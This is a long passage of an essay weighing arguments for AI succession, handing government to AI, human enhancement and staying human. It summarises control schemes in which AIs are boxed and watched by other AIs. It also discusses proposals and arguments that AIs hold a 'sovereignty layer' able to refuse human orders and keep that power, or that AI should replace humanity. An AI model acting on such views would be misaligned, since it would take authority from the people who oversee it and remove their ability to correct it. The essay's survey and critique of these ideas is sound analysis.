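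Ginevra Lily Davis's essay *The Silicon Man* proposes that creating our successors may fulfil humanity's purpose, and says that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Teslo, who quotes the line, calls the essay the best account of the impulse to welcome our own replacement. Davis's claim is hard to defend if taken literally, because evolution does not aim at anything. Humans evolved to be able to start wars and write operas as much as to refine silicon, and we cannot infer from these abilities alone which of them we should use. The claim is easier to understand as an invitation to find meaning in the work, since people have often wanted to be part of something that outlasts them. But they can find the same meaning in building machines that cure diseases without replacing humanity.

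### Worthy successors and empty ones

Most of these arguments would support handing over to almost any machine clever enough to take over, but Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, is more selective. His essays describe a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His two main conditions are that it be conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience, and that it keep developing new powers and new kinds of value instead of pursuing one fixed goal. Faggella doesn't think the current race between companies is likely to produce such a being, and he has called for international coordination to avoid building an unworthy one.

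His first condition addresses the worry that a successor might feel nothing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described such a future as a civilisation of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to benefit, "a Disneyland without children". If the machines have no experiences, the descendants Moravec hoped to be proud of would be more like a monument. This objection does not depend on a preference for humans, and even Page would presumably have seen little point in digital life that felt nothing.

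Some successionists reply that a mind able to do everything a human mind does would very probably be conscious, whatever it is made of. They may be right, but there is no agreed test for consciousness, and a machine that learned to talk from human writing would describe a rich inner life whether or not it had one. Wrongly stepping aside would also be worse than wrongly waiting. Waiting would only delay the succession somewhat if the machines turned out to be conscious, while stepping aside for machines that were not conscious might leave no one to notice the mistake. A person who becomes a machine by stages takes a similar risk, but may be able to report what is happening along the way.

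A being could be conscious and never stop growing, as Faggella requires, and still be miserable or cruel, or wipe people out without hesitation. He expects a worthy successor to reach forms of value that humans cannot conceive, so he is wary of holding it to human standards of kindness. Yet the people judging its worthiness have only human standards, and without them they cannot tell a worthy successor from a very powerful unworthy one. If they use those standards, they will probably add a condition that Faggella omits, that the successor treat existing people well. A machine that met this condition might have no reason to replace them.

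### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit sought to explain why succession appeals to people by asking what helps the belief spread. In his account, people who follow AI closely, and especially those who build it, see themselves as good people doing important work but also suspect that the work could end in disaster or make everyone obsolete. An ideology that presents the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the discomfort of holding both thoughts. Kulveit expected culture to keep producing such ideologies from existing ideas, including low opinions of humanity, arguments for the moral worth of AI and stories about unstoppable progress.

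Teslo overheard some people in San Francisco who were ready to accept the end of the human race if something better replaced it. Her anecdotes fit Kulveit's account, but they don't show that the speakers took this view to relieve discomfort.

Explaining why people believe something doesn't refute it. The wish to preserve humanity has an equally unflattering explanation, since evolution would have given us a strong attachment to our own kind whether or not our kind deserved it. Kulveit's explanation can still weaken one sort of evidence. If an engineer finds succession convincing mainly because thinking about it is calming, that calm is evidence about the engineer's situation and only slight evidence about the machines. Sutton's four steps and Faggella's conditions don't depend on the feeling, so a critic has to answer them directly.

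### Government as a service

A handover of government to machines is less drastic than succession, since nobody has to die or dwindle away. In *Against Against Handover*, Alexander treats government as a service that machines could automate like other services. People want fair courts and safe streets, and on this view how well these are provided matters more than who or what provides them. According to Parekh, the essay describes five versions of a handover: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first name presumably refers to the Turkish army, which for decades let politicians govern but removed governments that it thought had betrayed Kemal Atatürk's principles. A night-watchman state protects people from violence and theft and does little else.

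Alexander seems to prefer the fifth version, as Teslo reads him. If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The argument is that an AI that really wanted what was good for us, and knew far better than we do how to achieve it, would do worse if we kept interfering. Teslo asks how people could ever satisfy themselves that the AI was aligned, which the argument depends on.

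The fullest attempt at an answer is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by six authors, including the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and the team called it "the least bad plan we currently know of" when announcing it in July 2026. Without a change of course, the team expects superintelligence around 2030, followed by human extinction or by a tiny group of people holding irreversible power. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040.

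Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained on his blog how the plan works. The two governments locate an estimated 98.5% of advanced chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies keep training better AIs, up to a limit that both countries raise together. Training pauses in the mid-2030s, when the AIs are about as capable as the greatest human geniuses. Nobody needs to trust these AIs at first, because they run in guarded buildings they cannot escape, and other AIs watch them. Huge numbers of the genius-level AIs then spend years working on alignment, until people are very certain that they have fully aligned AIs.

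Around 2040, people would hand those AIs what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, while humans kept the "policy layer". An American president would still make day-to-day decisions. But if the president attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. Alexander would give AIs this power because by then the worst remaining dangers would come from humans, who might break the agreement between the two countries or start a war. The AIs would not have to be superintelligent yet. He would let them take until 2100 to make superintelligence safe if they asked for that long.

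This arrangement is much more modest than asking a godlike AI to arrange the world, but it may not stay that way. Whoever has the final say also decides what it covers, and officials may disagree about whether a law is ordinary policy or the first step of a coup. If the AI that guards the constitution also interprets it, humans can make policy only as long as the AI agrees that they are governing properly. The scenario also gives most of the world's people about a year to understand what is happening, and very little opportunity to refuse, because the AIs begin to earn trust in 2039 and receive power in 2040.

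### Self-determination, and the shortage of alternatives

Teslo would object to handover even if everything went according to plan. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under a permanent AI ruler, or when most of humanity would consent to one. She complains that advocates treat the end of human work as settled and have no satisfying account of how people would stay useful to one another. In the utopia they promise, a machine keeps us comfortable and decides where civilisation goes, which looks to her much closer to a dystopia.

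An advocate of handover might say that people already live this way. Few citizens have any real influence over their country's direction, and they let unelected judges and central bankers make some of its most important decisions. But voters can replace the politicians who appoint the judges, and a legislature can take back a central bank's powers. An AI that held the sovereignty layer could refuse to give it back, and part of the reason for giving it that layer is that humans might want it back for bad reasons.

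The disagreement is also about what government is, not only about safety. If government is only a service, it would be odd to feel a loss when a better provider takes over. People who share Teslo's worry think of self-government as something they do, like raising their own children, and would not be consoled to hear that an expert could do it better. Each view fits some of what governments do. Hardly anyone wants a personal say in the timing of traffic lights, but deciding what a society should try to become seems different, and an all-powerful AI would make that decision.

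Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, dislikes handover, but *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the alternatives people suggest are either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AIs in the first place. He thinks most company leaders know how unwelcome a handover would be and are "mumbling applause light terms" about democracy in the hope that someone will work out the rest. He quotes an OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, as saying that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to the machines, whatever their original goal, because that is now how organisations succeed.

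The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed a middle course in which well-behaved AIs monitor the others and keep the badly behaved ones too weak to endanger the world, while humans remain in control of the whole arrangement. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but points out that it needs a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz has surveyed only the plans he knows about, and others may be possible. Still, anyone who wants superintelligent machines and also wants humans to have final authority should explain how humans would keep it once the machines are much better than people at everything that keeping it requires.

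### Who actually wants a handover

Parekh reports that Teslo estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, and thought the share was higher among people in core roles inside them. Teslo had recently arrived in San Francisco, and the estimate is a personal impression, not a survey result. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes the related complaint that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, is too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to their machines. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus", but adds that many who expect a handover don't think it would be good.

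In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She linked this view to Amodei, the company's head, citing his past remarks. In February he had said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" we would want to turn decisions over to AI. In 2024 he had imagined AIs leading scientific laboratories and giving humans instructions, and a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. Mills also reported his view that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

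Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that carries out a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026). Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month.

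Amodei's denial did not satisfy everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) observed that he had pointed to essays and interviews in which he defended democratic oversight but had not addressed the remarks at issue. Axios stood by its report. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. One of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, spoke in a 2025 interview of expecting a "handoff". Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, came to the opposite conclusion about Amodei, finding the denial consistent with his earlier public statements and calling the original report's framing uncharitable.

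Most of the examples fall on the safe side of Amodei's distinction. A self-driving car does not govern anybody, and even a laboratory run by an AI could answer to human owners and human law. The imagined economy is harder to place there, because deciding what to reward people for is a large part of governing. Amodei did offer it as one possibility, though, and said that the system could derive from human values. His distinction also becomes less clear as the tasks get bigger. Managing a hospital is a task, and so is managing a country's health service. A society that delegated such tasks one after another, always for good reasons and with democratic approval, might end up handing over control without anyone ever having proposed it.

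### Back to becoming

Some people who dislike this prospect but expect superintelligence anyway favor becoming superintelligent themselves. Mills notes that Musk has backed technology to amplify the brain so that people would keep an advantage. Buterin came to the same view because he feared ending up as a pet.

Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's worry that within five, ten or twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more, because the systems that control the world will be "way beyond our understanding". No constitution can fix that, because voters who cannot follow what an AI is doing cannot supervise it, however many formal powers they have. Improving the voters' minds would at least be the right kind of remedy.

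In a discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader proposed such a remedy: raise the intelligence of the whole population and leave the hard questions to the wiser people who would result. Instead of building a superintelligence from scratch, humanity might upload some smart and wise people, run them at high speed and trust them to turn themselves into something that could prevent anyone else from building one. An author at the AI Futures Project was unpersuaded, objecting that enhanced people might race towards superintelligence faster than we do because they were cleverer, and that brain implants might drive some users slightly insane.

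The proposal also involves handing over control. Everyone who was not among the first uploads would depend on the uploads' good intentions, just as Alexander would depend on those of a godlike AI. The uploads would start out with human motives, but that is less reassuring to people who share Alexander's view that the worst dangers after 2040 will come from humans than to people who distrust machines. Becoming superintelligent after a handover would not give people back control. An AI that arranged the world well might help people become posthuman, and they would then understand its decisions much better than we could, but the AI would still be making them.

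## The case for staying human

Some people don't want companies to build superintelligent machines or anyone to become one. Some of them fear for the safety of those who would stay human. Others think becoming a machine would be bad for the person who does it, which is a reason to decline but not obviously a reason to stop other people from doing it.

### The same danger from either origin

De Garis's Terrans treat an advanced Cyborg as an artilect because they fear its power and unpredictability, which it would have even if it began as a human. The best outcome de Garis imagined for them was that artilects would ignore "puny humans" and leave the planet in search of bigger things. A former human who thinks a trillion times faster than other people could ignore them or get rid of them as easily as a machine could. Becoming superintelligent may protect those who do it, but on this view it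 does nothing for people who decline. De Garis also gave the Terrans a more personal reason, their horror at the thought of their own children becoming alien to them.

The transhumanist James Hughes thinks it matters whether superintelligent beings start out as humans or as machines, because this affects how fast the change comes and who oversees it. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) describes a woman who gets a brain implant for dementia and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing. She is still someone's daughter, and still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Hughes argues that enhanced people like her would arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate and fund, while superintelligent machines are arriving all at once from companies that don't understand them. He favours what he calls a conservative immigration policy for machines, giving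 them legal standing only as they earn trust.

Terrans fear advanced Cyborgs, though, and the woman with the implant is many upgrades short of one. Her example doesn't show when her neighbours should start worrying. Hughes also weakens his own reassurance by arguing that hostile posthumans already exist, namely billionaires whose wealth gives them superhuman powers of surveillance and political influence. If democracies cannot restrain these people now, they will struggle to do so once the same people have enhanced their brains. His point about pace still holds, because a society can watch a change that takes decades and stop it partway. A Terran could accept that and ask for a limit on enhancement instead of a complete ban.

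### Living beside posthumans

Many people who hope to become posthuman say they want ordinary humans to flourish alongside them. Torres calls this the coexistence view and contrasts it with the replacement view, on which posthumans should take humanity's place. Torres's prediction that coexistence would not last rests on three premises:

- Posthumans would run the world, so humans would be obsolete in science, technology, politics and the economy.
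- Humans would go on using finite resources that posthumans could put to purposes they thought better.
- Beings with that much power would not keep useless creatures that were in their way.

Torres asks why anyone would expect posthumans to keep us around. They could get rid of us without any cruelty if they were about as indifferent to us as a developer clearing a field is to the wildlife in it.

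Some people deny that humans would be useless. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down public arguments about AI risk into their steps, records three speakers who expected humans and AI to develop together, "with each needing the other". The economic principle of comparative advantage makes this hope more precise. Suppose that in an hour a posthuman can draw up 1,000 blueprints or tend 100 gardens, while a human can manage one blueprint or one garden. The posthuman is better at both jobs, but it gives up ten blueprints for every garden it tends, while the human gives up only one. If the posthuman trades the human five blueprints for each garden the human tends, both gain.

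The calculation compares trading only with leaving each other alone, and omits the option of taking the human's land. If the land and energy that keep the human alive for that hour could power a machine that tends three gardens, posthumans would gain more by taking them than by trading. The principle also doesn't guarantee a wage anyone can live on. Horses could still pull a plough after tractors arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them, so farmers stopped breeding them.

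Humans might not need wages if they had property. The economist Robin Hanson has compared humans in a robot economy to retired people, who produce little but live on what they own. Younger people could seize retirees' savings by force, but that would threaten the laws that protect everyone else's savings. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he argued that we should care more about sharing a legal system with robots than about sharing values with them. Bostrom similarly argued in his 2005 paper on posthuman dignity that laws against enslaving and killing people work even though citizens have very unequal abilities.

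But today's workers have an interest in pensioners' rights because they expect to grow old, whereas posthumans would not expect to become human. Posthumans could also protect their property from one another under laws that left humans out, much as European settlers had elaborate property law among themselves while they took other people's land. Hanson's argument works best if there are many grades between ordinary humans and the most advanced posthumans. Each grade would then have reason to worry that if those above it began taking property from those below, its own could be taken next.

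Goodwill might protect humans even if the law didn't. People protect wildernesses they will never visit, and feed old cats that no longer catch mice. A civilisation that could use all of the Sun's energy would also give up little by sparing humanity, because the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, answered in a 2024 essay that billionaires don't give strangers small sums just because they wouldn't miss the money. Goodwill would protect us only if at least some posthumans cared about us and the others let them act on it.

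People who had become posthuman might be better candidates for this than new machines, since they would remember being human and might have human relatives. But some of the people now working on the technology don't seem especially attached to humanity. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated at length before agreeing that the human race should survive. It also quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he has met many people in AI who think it would be good to "wipe out people".

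Torres calls coexistence between humans and posthumans "totally implausible". That is too strong, because a minority of posthumans who cared about humans might protect them, especially if the rest didn't want to unsettle the law. But humans would depend on an arrangement they could no longer enforce.

### More than a human can use

The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects to radical enhancement partly for the sake of the person who would undergo it. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued against Kurzweil, Bostrom, Hughes and Aubrey de Grey, a researcher who hopes to defeat ageing. His central idea was species-relativism, which Hughes summarises as the view that our values depend on what we are, so we have no reason to want experiences and capacities that would turn us into something else. Bostrom's tribe in the valley should want to see the plains beyond the ridge, because the same people would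 be there to enjoy them. Agar doubts that the same person would be there to enjoy a posthuman life, so a life that is wonderful for a posthuman may be of no use to a human.

Agar accepts some enhancement. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he distinguished what a capacity lets us get done from the value of exercising it. More capacity is usually better for getting things done, but the value of exercising it may rise for a while and then fall, as the activity loses what made it matter to us. A runner who takes twenty minutes off their marathon time has gained something, but one who could cover the distance in four seconds would have no pace to judge and no exhaustion to overcome. Anyone who just wants to reach the finish can take a car, which suggests that people should often improve their tools rather than their bodies and brains.

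Agar also distrusts the satisfaction that posthumans would report. He compared radical enhancement to *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a film in which contented alien duplicates replace the people of a small town and tell the remaining humans that they will be happier after the change. That may be true, but it doesn't give the humans a reason to agree, because the new satisfaction would come from values they don't now have. Bostrom would instead compare the change to growing up. Which comparison fits better probably depends on how far and how fast the person changes.

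Hughes replies that no sharp line separates humans from posthumans. People have already adopted fire, eyeglasses, vaccines and cochlear implants without becoming a new species. But two things can differ without a sharp line between them, as day and night do, and Agar's later argument assumes only that at some point additional capacity begins to take away more than it adds. He can't say exactly where that point is, and it may come much later for a mathematician who longs to understand more than any human brain can hold than for someone who mainly enjoys gardening. His argument therefore gives many people a good reason to stay human, but only a weak reason to make everyone else do so.

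### Nature and dignity

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that enhancement threatens the equality of persons. He feared that children whose parents chose their genes could not regard themselves as the sole authors of their own lives, or as their parents' equals. Bostrom answered that nobody chooses their own genes, so a girl whose parents selected hers has as much choice about her life as one who got hers by chance, and perhaps more if the selection gave her wider abilities. Habermas could reply that genes received by chance are not part of anyone's plan for her. His objection barely applies to an adult who chooses to become superintelligent, though it does apply to the mother in de Garis's story who altered her baby's brain.

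In 2004 the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama named transhumanism as the world's most dangerous idea. He had already argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that people have equal rights because they share an essential human quality beneath their differences of talent, beauty and race. He called this quality "Factor X" and thought it could not be reduced to any single trait such as reason or feeling. If some people engineered themselves beyond it, the basis for equal rights might disappear. In the 2005 paper Bostrom replied that societies have extended full moral standing to more and more people without first agreeing on what they have in common, and could extend it to posthumans too. He thought posthumans could also have dignity in the older sense of a noble or admirable character.

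Bostrom's answer shows how humans might come to respect posthumans, but Fukuyama also worried about whether posthumans would respect humans. Agar thought that posthumans might have a higher moral status than ours, and that even conscientious ones might then sacrifice humans for important ends, as scientists now sacrifice mice. The philosopher Allen Buchanan disagrees. He argues that moral status has a threshold, and that any being that can reason about right and wrong has full status, however much cleverer others may be. This argument would protect humans only if posthumans also found it convincing.

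### The reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that much opposition to enhancement comes from a preference for whatever already exists. There is good evidence for such a preference. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then offered to let them trade one for the other. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had.

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask whether reducing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are in effect claiming that the present level is about the best possible. That may be true, but it would be a remarkable coincidence, so they owe an explanation.

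Suppose a critic says that raising everyone's IQ by ten points would be bad because people would get bored with ordinary jobs and invent more dangerous weapons. By the same reasoning, lowering it by ten points should give us contented workers and fewer dangerous weapons, yet hardly anyone would support that. The critic could reply that evolution has brought us to the best level. But evolution favored traits that helped people leave descendants when food was scarce and large heads made childbirth dangerous, so the best level for a good life today could easily be higher. The critic might also argue that the change would be costly or risky. That is a legitimate reason to oppose it, but it accepts that higher intelligence might be worth having if people could get it safely.

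Bostrom and Ord added a second test for people who worry that any change would be disruptive. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate, so people take it. Years later the poison begins to clear, and everyone will slowly become cleverer than before the accident. If people should not add fresh poison to keep intelligence where it is, it is hard to see why they should have refused the therapy had there never been any poison.

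These tests make a strong case for modest enhancement, but they are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. They suggest that life would get better if we became somewhat more intelligent, but not how far that improvement would continue. Doubling or halving everyone's height would be bad, and a person who thinks so need not be biased. Likewise, someone can object without bias both to making people a million times cleverer and to reducing them to the intelligence of lizards.

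A transhumanist could answer by raising intelligence in steps of ten points and asking the question again after each one. But the people answering would have changed too. If Agar is right about the body snatchers, their approval of the latest step would not show that the original humans had reason to begin. The tests also concern changes to people's own intelligence, so they don't show that a company should build a separate machine, which leaves everyone's intelligence where it was.

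### Tools without a successor

People might be able to get most of what they want from technology without becoming superintelligent machines or building them. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defends this position in detail. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the misuse of powerful technologies. He describes the most dangerous AI as one that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system that lacks one of these, such as a brilliant but narrow chess program, can still be very useful. A system that matches or exceeds the best humans in all three could replace people altogether.

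Aguirre wants governments to keep companies from combining all three at that level. They would cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that came too close to that combination. Within those limits, companies would build what he calls Tool AI, which could speed up science and improve medicine while people kept control. He thinks a fully autonomous superintelligence would be a "replacement species" even if it treated us well, because the future would belong to it. He writes mostly about machines, but he lists the bioengineering of humans among the things societies have already chosen to limit, so he seems unlikely to consider becoming superintelligent machines a safe alternative to building them.

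It is uncertain how much tools can do. A system that could work out how to stop ageing might need to be too general and independent to count as a tool. Aguirre also expects people to combine tools into larger systems under human oversight, and the overseers would be the slowest part, so people would always be tempted to remove them. Good neuroscience tools would help anyone trying to develop better brain implants, so a society that built only tools would still have to decide whether people could use them to become posthuman.

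In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) argues that calling AI systems superhuman encourages people to forget what they value about themselves. She describes these systems as "dark inside" and recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". Machines have improved greatly since then. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) mentions that an OpenAI model recently solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. This is consistent with Vallor's argument, because she had already granted that machines might far exceed us in speed and accuracy.

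Her argument is more useful for questioning the wish to become superintelligent than for making the machines safer, and she agreed with Bengio that powerful AI urgently needs better control. Someone who became enormously better at solving problems, but no better at love or friendship, would count as superintelligent by the usual definition and yet might not have a better life. Bostrom avoided this difficulty by including feeling among the capacities he wanted to extend, but many proposals for brain implants offer only speed.

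### A permanent childhood

Some people think it would be a tragedy to build only tools, even if tools could do a great deal. In the same letter, Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres quotes this passage and takes him to mean that failing to build superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe, a term Bostrom applied to the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as to extinction.

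The complaint is about the word "forever". Alexander wants a long delay, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander still supports a global pause. Aguirre would let humanity as a whole decide to build more powerful systems once it knew how to do so safely, so he doesn't insist on "forever" either. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. A later government could still repeal such a law if the danger passed.

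A temporary ban might become permanent. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers this unlikely. She compares people who worry about it to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. If superintelligence is so valuable, she argues, people won't forget about it. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, disagrees, arguing that AI progress depends on an enormous flow of investment that would be hard to restart after a pause, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. But wolajacy also expects computer chips to keep improving in the long run, which would make superintelligence cheaper to attempt with every decade. This suggests a long delay rather than a permanent childhood. A long delay would still matter to people who hope superintelligence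 will save them from dying of old age, and for them the early grave may be the more serious half of Alexander's warning.

Comparing civilisation to a child also assumes that we know what it should grow into. We know what adults are like, but nobody has seen a mature civilisation, and a Terran might say that maturity includes the ability to refuse a dangerous offer. The comparison is awkward for Alexander's own plan too, since living under AIs that can overrule a president sounds more like childhood than anything in Aguirre's proposal. Alexander could answer that the AIs would help people become wise enough to do without a guardian. In that case people would grow up by changing themselves, and they would still depend on the AIs to give up control.

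## The claim that the choice is trivial

People who argue for becoming, building or staying human all treat becoming and building as different goals. Some people doubt that the difference matters. They argue that a transformed person would end up almost entirely machine, that becoming is no safer than building, that becoming is only an extension of medicine, or that nobody needs to decide yet. These arguments make the choice trivial in different senses, so a person can accept one and reject the rest.

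### The vanishing human part

Readers of de Garis's early essays complained that he had neglected the Cyborgs, and he answered them in the 2001 draft of his book. An artilect the size of an asteroid, de Garis wrote, would have about 10⁴⁰ components (a 1 followed by forty zeros), each of them a single atom, while a human has a "pitiful" 10¹⁰ neurons. People who turned themselves into such artilects piece by piece would therefore be "negligibly different" from artilects that engineers had built from scratch. This comparison is lopsided, because it counts every atom of the machine but treats a neuron, which contains trillions of atoms, as one component. His 2008 paper has a fairer one, based on how many bits (zeros or ones) a brain and a machine can each process in a second. The argument then runs as follows:

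1. A brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second.
2. A device small enough to hold in the hand could process about 10⁴⁰.
3. A part that does a negligible share of a mind's processing makes a negligible difference to what that mind is.
4. So a person joined to such a device would hardly differ from a machine with no human part.

De Garis reached the first figure by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 10,000 connections each and by ten signals a second. For the second, he assumed that a hand-held object contains a trillion trillion atoms, that each stores one bit, and that each can switch in a quadrillionth of a second. That comes to 10³⁹, which he rounded up to 10⁴⁰. By his figures, the brain supplies about one part in 10²⁴ of the combined processing, roughly the ratio of a quarter teaspoon of water to the world's oceans.

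The same method shows why the mother in his story needed to add only a grain to her baby's brain. A grain of sand half a millimetre across contains about 10¹⁹ atoms. If each atom switched 10¹⁵ times a second, the grain would process 10³⁴ bits a second, and the baby's brain would contribute one part in 10¹⁸ of the total.

These rates are close to the upper limits of what matter could do, and they assume that no atoms are needed for wiring, power or correcting errors. Heat is an even bigger problem. In a 2007 interview, Nason's *Hugo de Garis*, de Garis explained that destroying information produces heat and that ordinary circuits destroy it as they work, since a typical logic gate takes in two bits and puts out one. The heat builds up throughout a solid device but escapes only through its surface. Even at the theoretical minimum for each lost bit, a device that destroyed 10⁴⁰ bits a second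 would give off more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and the grain in the baby's head would give off more power than humanity uses. De Garis therefore relied on reversible computing, which keeps every bit and in theory produces almost no heat, but it would have to work nearly perfectly at the scale of single atoms. He also expected devices to store one bit on every atom by about 2020, which did not happen.

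If the numbers were smaller, de Garis's conclusion would still hold, but it would take longer to come true. Kurzweil, whose estimate for the brain is close to de Garis's, expected an ordinary personal computer of 2029 to match the processing power of a thousand human brains, and thought an inch-wide cube of nanotube circuits could match at least a million. A person joined to that cube would supply at most about a millionth of the processing. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks people will probably give up their biological brains altogether in the end. If they do, the share of living tissue will fall to zero.

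But Chalmers's case also shows that the share of processing is a poor measure of what remains of a person. An upload would contain no brain tissue, yet it might have all of the person's memories, affections and plans. De Garis admitted in 2008 that the best supercomputers were approaching the brain's bit rate and were still "far from being intelligent". Kurzweil also treated processing power as necessary but not sufficient for intelligence. If the processing rate doesn't measure how intelligent a mind is, the human share of that rate can't measure how much of the mind is human.

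The third premise also doesn't account for what the small part does. A driver supplies a tiny fraction of the power that moves a car but still decides where it goes. Two versions of a program with a billion lines can have opposite goals because one line is different. If the human part of a Cyborg set the goals, the Cyborg could be very unlike an artilect with goals of its own, even if the human part did almost none of the calculation.

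Unlike a car, a machine part that thinks trillions of times faster than the human part might have plans of its own and be able to outwit the human part, so the alignment problem that Musk's brain link left unsolved also arises here.

De Garis limited his claim in two ways that make it more plausible. He said there was little point in distinguishing advanced Cyborgs from artilects "at least from the point of view of a Terran", who fears a being's power whatever its origin. He also conceded that the distinction would be useful during the transition, while the human and machine parts still contributed comparable amounts. People would be choosing what to add and whether to continue during that period.

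### Keeping one's motives

The argument that a would-be Cyborg would find hardest to answer came out of a quarrel about de Garis. In September 1999, a member of the Extropians' mailing list who posted as den Otter passed on de Garis's forecast of war and an invitation to join a Cosmist or a Terran team, both of which de Garis apparently headed. In *Artilects & stuff*, den Otter (1999) guessed that he himself was a Terran, "though it sounds a bit Luddite". Another member asked which team suited someone who thought artilects were dangerous but couldn't be stopped for ever. Yudkowsky (1999), who had just turned 20 and wanted to build superintelligence quickly, suggested the "Grown-Ups Team", for people who thought AIs were extremely dangerous but "still not as dangerous as humans".

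Den Otter doubted that anybody could control how an AI developed, so he said he would join the uploading team instead. In *Re: Artilects & stuff*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied that this would gain him nothing. His argument has four steps:

1. As an uploaded person improves into a superintelligence, either some of the person's motives survive or none do.
2. If some survive, the same pattern could make a built machine reliably benevolent.
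3. If none survive, the person gains nothing, because the resulting mind wants nothing that the person wanted.
4. So becoming superintelligent is no safer than building a superintelligence.

Den Otter (1999) answered the next day that emotions might be arbitrary products of evolution, but they gave human life its meaning. He thought even the most superb superintelligence would be meaningless if nobody was there to appreciate it. The rational course, he argued, was to stay alive, enjoy pleasant emotions and look for a deeper meaning later, since there was no hurry. By his scoring, someone who creates a superhuman AI and dies in the process might earn ten points, whereas someone who uploads and lives forever earns an infinite number.

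The second score assumes that the person who uploads survives the process, which the third premise puts in doubt. It also doesn't favour uploading over building, because den Otter would score just as high if a benevolent machine kept him alive forever.

The two resumed the argument in March 2000. Yudkowsky now described the machine he wanted as a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act like an operating system for the solar system and prevent anyone from harming anyone else. He also put the third premise more bluntly in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), writing that someone who kept no shred of their thoughts, emotions and original motives would be dead "as clearly as if you'd put a bullet through your head". Even a reader who agrees with the philosopher Derek Parfit that identity is not what matters in survival would find little to value in such a successor.

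He thought the members of a group could not all become superintelligent at the same pace. The first to rewrite their own code would get far ahead of the others and end up in control, so each member of a group of a thousand had at most a 0.1% chance of being that person. He put the chance that a built machine would turn out well at 30%, a figure he had "pulled out of thin air", and later at between 10% and 70%. In the same thread, den Otter (2000), who preferred a little control to none, pointed out that a figure with no basis could just as well be below 0.1%.

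Yudkowsky also feared that uploading and rapid improvement would drive a human mind insane. After damage to the right side of the brain, some people don't know that their arm or leg is paralysed. They invent excuses for not moving it and grow angry with anyone who contradicts them. An upload that had gone wrong might be just as unable to notice the fault. Yudkowsky would sooner trust a machine designed from the start to change itself.

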